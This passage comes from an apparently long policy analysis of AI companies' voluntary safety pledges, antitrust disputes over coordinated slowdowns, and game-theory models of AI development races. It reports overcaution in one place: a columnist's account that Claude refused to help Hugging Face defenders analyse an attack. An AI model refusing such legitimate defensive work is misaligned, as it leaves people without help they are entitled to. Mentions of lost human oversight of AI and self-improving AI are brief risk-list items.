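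The agency would have more trouble showing that companies had broken their pledges. Kelley Drye acknowledged that the wording gave companies "wiggle room", but thought the agency could already act on the promises to test for listed risks and to report capabilities and limitations. A company that promised outside tests and ran none would have little defence, but one that promised to "prioritize" research could point to almost any research, as Company B could to its four specialists.

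However, the FTC judges a promise by the "net impression" it leaves on a reasonable consumer. Someone who hears that independent experts tested a model might well imagine more than two days' work, so vague wording protects a company less than it would in a contract dispute. The agency would still have to establish what consumers understood by "external testing" and how far the company fell short of it. Most of its privacy cases have ended in settlements, so it has fewer court decisions to guide it.

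Brandie Nonnecke, who directed a technology policy laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, expected the promised tests and reports to produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence (*Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, 2023). Such evidence would help more against a company that tested its models and then misdescribed the results than against one that did very little and described it accurately.

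Deception law is also poorly suited to reassuring competitors. It exists to protect consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of how well its maker secures the model weights. Private parties can't sue under the FTC Act, so a company that suspects a rival of cheating can only complain to the agency. By the time a case ends, both companies may have released several more models. Some later statutes directly penalize companies for breaking published safety promises, but no such law existed in July 2023.

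### The critics of 2023

Some critics attributed the vagueness to how the White House had obtained the pledges. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, suggested in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) that the wording reflected what the companies were willing to accept. She thought the government should regulate them instead of compromising with them. In the same article, Nonnecke said the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded", a more sceptical view than she took in her own essay six days later.

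Amba Kak, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to what the negotiations had left out. In the institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, she called the list of pledges "comfortable to business as usual". The companies had promised to research privacy and bias, where she said there was already plenty of good research, but had promised nothing about competition. She wanted a wider public debate, which would raise issues that companies were unlikely to accept voluntarily because doing so might affect how they made money.

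Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the 2023 pledge "toothless" and expected little to change, according to Tampa Free Press' *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed*. James Steyer, head of the non-profit Common Sense Media, told the Associated Press that many technology companies had failed to keep past voluntary pledges.

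Hosseini thought the pledges could do harm, because people might believe they were safer when nothing had changed. He wanted monitoring, and sanctions for companies and countries that didn't comply. Morar and Trivedi feared that toothless self-regulation might anger Congress and regulators and lead them to write bad rules, but they gave the companies some credit for "reasonably detailed statements of intent".

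### The defence of loose wording

Bender's explanation for the vagueness can also be used to defend it. In a New York Times column excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?*, Kevin Roose wrote that getting these companies to agree to anything was a step forward, since they included "bitter rivals". The companies disagreed about giving models away, so a precise rule on releasing weights might well have led one of them to refuse to sign. Accountable Tech campaigns for tighter control of the industry, but its *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) applauded the administration for bringing the largest AI companies together.

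Wide agreement matters for coordination because a single powerful company that stays out can put pressure on everyone who joins. Fist thought the seven signatories included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems, which made the pledges "a meaningful development". But if getting every company to sign requires a promise they can all keep without changing anything, no company learns much from its rivals' signatures.

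Nonnecke defended the voluntary pledges by arguing that binding rules might not have survived in court. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, judges found that a Maryland law violated online platforms' freedom of speech by forcing them to publish information about political advertisements. She argued that a law forcing AI companies to open their models and data might fail in the same way, whereas companies could agree to do so without a legal fight. Nonnecke also wrote that the companies had committed to tools giving auditors and researchers access to data and models, but the July text contains no such promise. It includes rewards for finding flaws, and mentions such tools only for checking whether a company's system produced a piece of content. If a specialist who welcomed the pledges could read more into them than the companies had promised, ordinary consumers could easily do the same.

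Defenders can also point to later events. In October 2023 OpenAI described its progress on the July pledges and the safety framework it was developing, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. Seven months later, the companies in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks. This sequence fits the idea that loose promises prepare the way for precise ones, and OpenAI itself connected its pledges to its framework. It is weaker evidence that the pledges caused the change, because Anthropic published its first framework less than two months after the White House announcement and may have been working on it already. In 2023 Ee and O'Brien thought it too early to know whether the pledges would help bring about regulation or hinder it.

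Some of the vagueness also reflected real uncertainty. The White House document calls the testing of models "an open area of scientific inquiry", and in July 2023 nobody knew exactly which results should stop a release. A precise threshold might have been wrong, and companies might have kept to it long after learning that. This uncertainty reasonably excuses the missing thresholds, but not the missing deadlines or the missing verifier. Wang and colleagues recommend, for example, that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, describing what they have done about each part of it. Companies could have promised that in 2023 without any advance in testing.

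## The case against letting rivals coordinate on safety

Precise terms, inspections and penalties would make a shared pledge more reassuring to a careful company, but also more like a cartel, in which competitors agree to limit what they sell so that they can all charge more. A cartel harms customers more when its members keep the agreement than when they cheat, so people who fear coordination between AI companies may worry more about a pledge that works than about a vague one.

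### Whether companies need one another to be careful

Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to give the public safe and secure products, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. A company can hire testers, fix the flaws they find and postpone a release without asking its competitors. *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (Townhall, 2026) goes further, inferring that because the leading companies could slow down whenever they liked, they really want to slow their competitors and crush start-ups.

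OpenAI's pause in September shows that a company can act alone. But Kanter's argument covers only a company's own products, and testing one model doesn't make a rival's safer. The columnist's inference about motive is weaker still, because a company that wanted everyone to slow down for safety would make the same request as one that wanted to hold back its competitors.

### The charge of entrenchment

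Many critics say that shared limits would protect the companies already in front. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, predicts that heavy regulation would "strangle new companies in the cradle" because only rich, established firms could afford to comply. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (Townhall, 2026) compares the AI companies to the airlines that dominated their regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board. It says the board never approved a new major airline in forty years.

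The argument depends largely on fixed costs. If every developer had to spend $10 million a year on outside audits, a company with annual revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.025% of it, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The columnist points out that Amodei's September essay asks for audits but not for product liability, which would cost a company more as its products did more.

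Amodei had already answered this charge in August, in a post archived by the newsletter The Code. He said Anthropic tried to make proposals that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a size threshold, which he gave as $500 million. He also wanted stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and pacing that would limit only the very best models and let others catch up. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he thought the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

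An exemption for small companies solves most of the problem of fixed costs, at least until a start-up grows past the threshold. The effect of pacing on competition is harder to judge. If the leaders had to stop at some level of capability for a year, a company four months behind could catch up. But a newcomer with a better method couldn't overtake them, and the leaders would keep their customers, data centres and well-known brands. A limit that also bound the companies behind them would preserve the current ranking.

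It therefore matters who writes the limit. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to leaving the rules to "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere had signed pledges in September 2023 and again in Seoul, so Gomez presumably does not object to shared promises in general. He saw Amodei's plan as the latest attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

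### What competition can expose

Rivalry can also expose weak safety claims. A company that doubts a competitor's safeguards has a commercial reason to test them and publicise the result. If both companies have agreed on the same safeguard, neither gains much by pointing out that it works badly.

In July, for example, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was attacked. The first Townhall columnist reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude, but Claude refused to help, so the defenders used a Chinese model. The columnist blames the kind of rules that Anthropic wants for everyone. If every company had the same restriction, the defenders would have had no alternative, and nobody could have shown so easily that the restriction was too broad.

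Customers are much more likely to notice that a model refuses their requests than that it could help someone make a pathogen, so competition for customers will do less to expose that danger. Rivals can also agree to test each other's models for flaws, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a joint evaluation in 2025.

### Who should set the pace

Some opponents of coordination agree that the race is dangerous. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom and thinks a few unrestrained companies fighting for customers and investment will produce the worst outcomes. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

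Karpf wants government to do the supervising. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the fines for disobedience are severe. Without that threat, he expects the relationship between evaluators and AI companies to be closer to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

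The two Townhall columnists also distrust coordination, but they expect government to make matters worse. One doubts the competence of regulators in Washington and points out that slowing American companies would not slow criminals or Chinese military laboratories. Karpf's argument supports more public control of companies, while the columnists would leave more to competition. Amodei is closer to Karpf than either camp's language suggests. He wrote in September that the most effective way to pace AI was to regulate every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate.

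### The September dispute over a waiver

In the same essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express. The request was modest compared with the rest of his plan, but several current and former officials responded to it within a week.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, wrote on 14 September that existing laws could deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and had no exemption for AI. Her successor, Andrew Ferguson, spoke at Georgetown University the next day. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He said that if companies asked for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought they were seeking "barriers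 to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge".

Mondaq also quotes Ferguson telling an audience in Washington that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", a moat being an advantage that keeps competitors out. In August he had described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious", cited their almost weekly releases, and thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A regulator who sees a healthy market has good reason to resist new barriers to it. But in September he objected to regulation combined with an exemption, and he said less about an exemption on its own.

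Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general in charge of the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. On 17 September he said the administration was considering updating its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks to cover new threats from AI. Any frontier company that wanted to discuss a concern would get a meeting, but none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish.

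OpenAI also disagreed with Anthropic about the need for a waiver, and its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been discussing safety for several weeks and didn't need one. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* suggests this may be because the talks concerned cooperation on safety rather than an agreement to slow development. Talking still carried some risk. Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, and *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

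By 7 October the companies had taken the matter to Congress and federal regulators. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, describes a request for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown, well beyond a waiver for conversations. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies also questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

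### Harmful or merely unnecessary

Ferguson, Gomez and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, think an antitrust exemption would do harm. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Woodward and Lehane think companies can cooperate on safety without an exemption. So does Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, whose *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Khan mainly calls for enforcing existing law against dangerous products.

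Kanter says that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption from antitrust law because the law doesn't prohibit it. He also fears that an exemption could protect a cartel.

Evidence that lawyers were blocking useful safety work would weaken the claim that an exemption is unnecessary. But Sacks or Ferguson could still reply that letting companies restrict competition would harm the public more than losing that safety work. Companies might also need an exemption for a joint pause even if they don't need one for sharing warnings.

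In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". But they also propose a structure for safety talks between competitors until Washington has better leadership.

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of unnamed antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. The Chamber asked how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires a slower or coordinated release of new capabilities. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed agency guidance, which only explains how the agencies intend to enforce the law. At least one was open to an exemption.

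The experts who opposed an antitrust exemption gave different reasons. One warned that industries had a long history of "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought Congress would write a rule that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies could easily amend or withdraw guidance. This expert also worried that if safety could excuse a loss of competition, other social and economic goals would soon become excuses too. One of the firmest opponents wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to prevent catastrophe themselves.

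### The case for a narrow exemption

Supporters of an exemption reply that legal uncertainty is already preventing useful work. Their best example is distillation, in which one company trains a model on the answers of another company's model to copy its abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that Chinese developers use deceptive accounts to distill American models. An American company sees only the attacks on its own service, so several companies would have to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use to see the whole campaign.

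Chris Meserole, the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told lawmakers that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said, because of antitrust concerns. His example is specific, but he speaks for an industry body that would benefit from clearer protection. The Just Security article concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. The joint exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only models already on sale, possibly because the companies feared regulators or wanted to keep unreleased models secret from each other.

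Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks the law should accommodate many kinds of cooperation. Companies could test each other's models, report accidents and near misses, exchange safety methods, share computing power, build models for safety tests and agree on technical standards. They could also agree to pause when a model crossed a safety threshold. He focuses on direct dealings between companies because these allow deeper technical exchange and binding commitments, while a body like the Forum is better suited to general principles and some information sharing.

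*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes different protections for information sharing and joint research. Congress could protect companies that share information about dangers by copying the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers competitors who exchange certain information for cybersecurity purposes. The antitrust agencies could issue guidance promising to weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. They could still prosecute collusion. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, but Felstead saw some hope of new ones because Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, had voted against the withdrawal.

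Pauses need stronger protection, because they limit what companies produce. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which treats joint research ventures more leniently but excludes agreements to restrict output. The amendment would allow a restriction only if companies could show that it reduced a risk. A specific discovery, such as a new vulnerability or a dangerous capability, would have to trigger the restriction. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review, though Felstead leaves open by whom. These conditions would make it hard to disguise a permanent limit on competition as a pause. In his later article on pauses, Felstead rejects any "general dispensation from antitrust law" for AI companies.

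The Just Security writers support a bill that two Democrats and two Republicans introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. They are not disinterested, since their Law Reform Institute advised the sponsors. The bill would protect companies that share information or help each other to deal with six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or use of AI as a weapon by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this seriously threatens national security;
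- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- certain serious threats to critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or disable AI;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- weak protection against unauthorised access, where this creates one of these dangers or a listed country directs the intrusion.

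The bill would also protect agreements to delay the development or release of a model in response to these risks. For example, companies that want to give the government more than the 30 days of early access suggested in a recent executive order, but fear losing ground if they wait alone, could agree to wait together.

A company that relied on this protection would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address a listed risk. It would need internal controls to limit other uses of any information or help it received, and would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that broke antitrust law. A court could also stop a delay made in good faith if the delay was reasonably likely to increase the risks.

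The sole-purpose requirement is strictly worded but may be difficult to apply, because a delay that gives testers more time can also keep a cheaper competitor off the market. Lawmakers have added the bill to the annual defence bill, according to a Bloomberg account relayed by Asianet Newsable. The account describes protection for sharing information but doesn't mention delays.

### Sharing warnings and limiting pace

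The objections to coordination are weakest against the exchange of technical warnings. A company can tell a rival about a stolen password or a trick that defeats both their safeguards without revealing anything about its prices or its next release. Companies cannot simply protect themselves individually, because the evidence of an attack may be scattered among several of them. Waiting for a public decision before passing on an urgent warning would also make little sense.

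The charge of entrenchment still applies to some information sharing. Start-ups and SpaceXAI are outside the Frontier Model Forum, so its members could become safer while everyone else remained exposed. The July bill would reduce that problem by protecting smaller developers too. Distillation is a harder case, because stopping it may keep dangerous capabilities from spreading but also protects the leading companies from cheaper imitators. Those companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to describe distillation as a safety problem.

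Companies that coordinate can also reveal too much to each other. A joint test of an unreleased model might show a competitor how capable the model is and when it is likely to be released. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division before Woodward, said in April that his team was concerned about unlawful information sharing and other collaboration. He also said he was open to new approaches. Companies could limit what they reveal by giving test results to an outside body and not discussing release plans.

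Common safety standards are easier to criticize for entrenching the largest companies, especially if those companies write them around methods that only they can afford. Open membership and public drafts would help outsiders object before a standard became established.

Nearly all the objections apply to limits on pace. Such limits can keep newcomers from overtaking the leaders, and they remove some of the pressure that exposes bad products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat these limits as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. Kanter's point that each company can be careful alone is less persuasive for limits on pace, because a company that slows down alone falls behind rivals that continue.

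The argument for a public decision is much stronger. A joint slowdown would affect patients waiting for new medicines, businesses waiting for better tools, and people at risk from a dangerous model, and none of them would have a vote in a meeting of AI companies. Felstead would prefer that Congress require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. The July bill would instead let the companies choose when to delay. They would have to notify the Justice Department, which could block a delay only by persuading a court.

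## Whether companies would hold back if their rivals did

Legal permission to slow down together helps only companies that would slow down if they trusted one another. Simple arithmetic from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish these companies from those that would rather pull ahead.

### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two AI companies must each decide whether to finish their safety tests before a release or cut them short. Neither learns the other's choice in time to react. Each outcome has a score for how good it is for a company, including its profits, its reputation and its fear of a disaster. If both are careful, each gets 3. If both cut corners, each gets 1. A company that is careful alone gets 0, because it pays for the tests and loses customers to its rival. The remaining score, for cutting corners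 while the rival is careful, determines which game the companies are playing.

| Company A's choice | A's result if B is careful | A's result if B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Cut corners (assurance game) | 2 | 1 |
| Cut corners (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |

If the lone corner-cutter gets 2, the companies are in an assurance game, where each prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will be careful. Then A can expect:

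- from being careful, 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p;
- from cutting corners, 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

Being careful is better for company A when 3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2, where p is A's estimate of the chance that company B will be careful. If A puts that chance at 40 per cent, care is worth 1.2 and cutting corners 1.4, so A cuts corners. At 60 per cent, care is worth 1.8 and cutting corners 1.6. A pledge that raised A's estimate from 40 to 60 per cent would therefore change its decision, even if nobody could punish a broken promise. But mistrust can also sustain itself, because two companies that expect each other to cut corners will both do so, confirming their expectations.

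If the lone corner-cutter gets 4, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. A still expects 3p from being careful, but now expects 4 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from cutting corners, which is 1 more whatever A believes about B. Even if A were certain that B would be careful, it would get 4 by cutting corners and 3 by being careful. So both cut corners and get 1 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had been careful.

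In this game, a pledge changes a company's choice only if breaking it carries a penalty. Let d be the chance that someone detects a broken pledge, and F the penalty the company then suffers, such as a fine, lost customers or staff who leave. Cutting corners is then worth 1 + 3p − dF, so care is better only if dF > 1. A penalty of 4 is too small if the chance of detection is 20 per cent (0.2 × 4 = 0.8), but large enough if it is 30 per cent (0.3 × 4 = 1.2). Vague wording weakens a pledge here by reducing d.

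Small penalties are more useful in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game, care is the better choice when a company's confidence that its rival will also take care, p, is greater than (1 − dF)/2. An expected penalty (dF) of 0.4 therefore lowers the confidence it needs from 50 to 30 per cent. The same penalty would not change a company's choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

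### Promises that cost nothing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and doesn't bind the sender. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that plans to cut corners gets 4 if its rival is careful and 1 if its rival cuts corners too. It will therefore promise to be careful as readily as an honest company would, so the rival can't tell from the promise whether the company will be careful.

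A nonbinding promise has a better chance in the assurance game. If B believes A's promise, B's best choice is to be careful, and A then does better by keeping its word (3) than by breaking it (2). But B still has some reason for doubt, because A would make the same promise even if it were nervous enough to plan on cutting corners. In that case, A would get 2 if B were careful and only 1 if B cut corners too.

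The promise would be more convincing if a careless company did worse against a careful rival than against another careless one. Suppose customers compared the two companies and left the careless one, so that it got 0.5 instead of 2. A company planning to cut corners would then want its rival to do the same, so it would have no reason to encourage the rival to be careful. Customers and regulators who compare companies can therefore make promises easier to believe. A company can also make its promise more believable by doing something that would hurt a careless company, such as letting outsiders examine an unfinished model.

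### When companies meet again

AI companies release new models several times a year, so a company that cheats may face a less trusting rival next time. Suppose A and B are in the prisoner's dilemma, and after each release there is an even chance of another, so they can expect two releases on average. Each can either cut corners every time, or be careful until the other cheats and cut corners from then on.

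If both companies start carefully, each expects a total of 6. A company that cuts corners against a careful rival gets 4 at first and then 1 per release, for an expected total of 5. If both always cut corners, each expects 2, and a company that starts carefully against a rival that cuts corners expects 1. Starting carefully is now the better response to a careful rival, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The company should again start carefully only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the chance of another release is four in five, that threshold falls to 12.5 per cent.

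However, repetition helps only if future releases matter enough to the companies. If the chance of another release falls below one in three, a company gains by cheating even against a rival that is certain to start carefully. If cheating can go unnoticed for two releases instead of one, that threshold rises from 33 to about 58 per cent. And if companies think that the first to build some very powerful system will win for good, the release before it may be the last one that counts, so they would have the least fear of retaliation at the most dangerous point.

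Retaliation is also an awkward way to enforce safety. If a company responds to a careless rival by cutting its own safety tests, it punishes the rival but leaves the public with two unsafe models.

### More rivals, and unequal ones

With more companies, a careful company has to trust all of its rivals. Suppose the seven companies that signed pledges in July 2023 are in an assurance game with the same threshold of one-half, and a single company cutting corners leaves every careful company with a payoff of 0. If a company thinks each of its six rivals is 90 per cent likely to be careful, independently of the others, the chance that all six are careful is 53 per cent. At 89 per cent each, the chance falls to just under 50 per cent, and the company cuts corners.

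Rivals may also face different payoffs. If A would get 2 by cutting corners alone but B would get 4, B cuts corners whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects 0 from being careful and 1 from cutting corners, so it cuts corners too, although it would have been careful if B had been. An observer who sees both racing can't tell that one of them wanted to stop.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated races in which players copied whoever did well. Unsafe play fell under almost all the conditions tested when a few players had far more connections than the rest. Whether each player competed with everyone or only with four neighbours made little difference to safety. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a minority of its members. The simulated populations ranged from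 100 to 1,024 players, so the result may apply better to AI developers in general than to the handful of companies at the frontier.

### How much the winner gains

Researchers disagree about how much the winner of an AI race would gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even if a catastrophe would hit everyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about states, argues that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage and that racing is in nobody's self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

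Whether companies would hold back if their rivals did could depend on how high the risk of disaster is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader holds back at some point until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. In between, both racing and holding back are stable, as in the assurance game, so the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

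The low-risk case isn't always a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that both firms' profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they race and 5 per cent if they both slow to the speed of safety. Racing together is then better for both firms unless it adds a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 5 per cent a year. Below that level, they have no shared interest in slowing down, and keeping a pledge to do so would mean giving up profits for other people's benefit. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that firms that cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

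### Whether it helps to know a rival's strength

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the best-known models of an AI race, with a result that is uncomfortable for anyone who favours openness. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

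A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has raised the risk of disaster by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

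With two teams, enmity (e) of 1 and a skill range (μ) of 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity is one-half, neither takes any risks. Greater differences in skill also make the race safer, because a team then gains less by cutting safety.

The result about information is less intuitive. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

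- 0 per cent if no team knows any capability;
- 33 per cent if each team knows only its own;
- 42 per cent if both teams know both.

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. If both teams know how their skills compare, the stronger one always wins, but it has to cut safety when the other is close behind. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Which of these two cases is safer can change when enmity is low and skill matters little, but teams are always safest when they know neither their own skill nor their rival's.

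This result seems to count against the pledge to report publicly what each AI system can do, but it doesn't show that inspections of safety work would make a race more dangerous. The teams in the model choose their safety level only once, and they learn about each other's capability but not each other's safety levels. None of them can reward a careful rival or respond to a careless one.

Secrecy about capability can do harm when firms can respond to each other. In another version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh let a firm hide its progress until it releases a product. The longer the firm hides its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. In both models, a close race between firms that can't restrain each other is dangerous. The models differ on the value of information because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model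 can't do anything useful with it.

### One careful company or a common rule

The effect of one company's restraint also depends on how its rivals respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies competing during a "takeoff", the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a rule that sets the same pace for all three, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

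In this model, extra safety work is a poor substitute for slowing down. If all three companies raised the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5 per cent to 25 per cent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would still be 53.6 per cent. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for audits but sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow the race.

These figures aren't forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from another group's worked example, and the strength of competition in the model was set so that the companies would choose to race at the assumed speed. Since the model assumes such a race, it can show what might follow from one but isn't evidence that companies are in one.

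### Pledges with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies pledges more directly, using game theory to compare ways of enforcing safety in a race with a large prize. Players compete in pairs, and each can develop AI safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is cheaper and 1.5 times as fast, but a player who chooses it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, players tend to copy strategies that have done well.

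Without pledges or punishment, the outcome depends on the chance of disaster:

- Below 33 per cent, players choose to be unsafe, and as a group they do better that way.
- Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would do better as a group by being safe, but unsafe play spreads.
- Above 78 per cent, safe play spreads without help.

In the first of these results, a 30 per cent chance of disaster is acceptable only because the risk-taker is the sole victim, whereas a real AI accident could hurt people who had no part in the race.

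The researchers then let players make a mutual pledge before they begin. It takes effect only if both agree, and a player who refuses may take risks without punishment. If a player pledges and then cheats, either the other player or an outside institution can slow the cheater down. A player who punishes a cheater also loses some speed.

In much of the middle range of risk, the most successful players pledge, play safe if the other player also pledges, and punish those who break their pledge. They play unsafe against anyone who refuses to pledge, so refusing brings no advantage over them. Pledges therefore make players safer in the range where the group needs it. Where the risk is low, players who want to go fast openly decline to pledge. Punishing all unsafe play, by contrast, can stop players from taking risks that would leave the group better off.

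Enforcement by an institution gives similar results, although a weaker sanction improves safety less in the middle range. Punishment by other players lets some cheats survive if it is weak or greatly reduces the punisher's own payoff. Han and colleagues don't report results for a pledge with no sanction, but their assumptions suggest that a cheat would lose only the small amount deducted for making the pledge and could exploit players who are safe only when they have an agreement. An unenforced pledge would not protect those players in the middle range, where unsafe play already spreads among players who make no promises.

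The sanctions are also severe. In the main example, punishment reduces a cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a player who was safe all along. A company that lost a few customers after breaking a pledge would suffer much less. Players in the model can see who cheated, but the wording of the 2023 pledges makes that hard.

### People in a simulated race

People may not behave as the models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology.

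In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately. A player who chose unsafe development against a safe rival earned 2.4 units, while the rival earned 0.6. If both made the same choice, they earned 2 units each for unsafe development and 1 each for safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from then on. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and the two split the prize if they tied.

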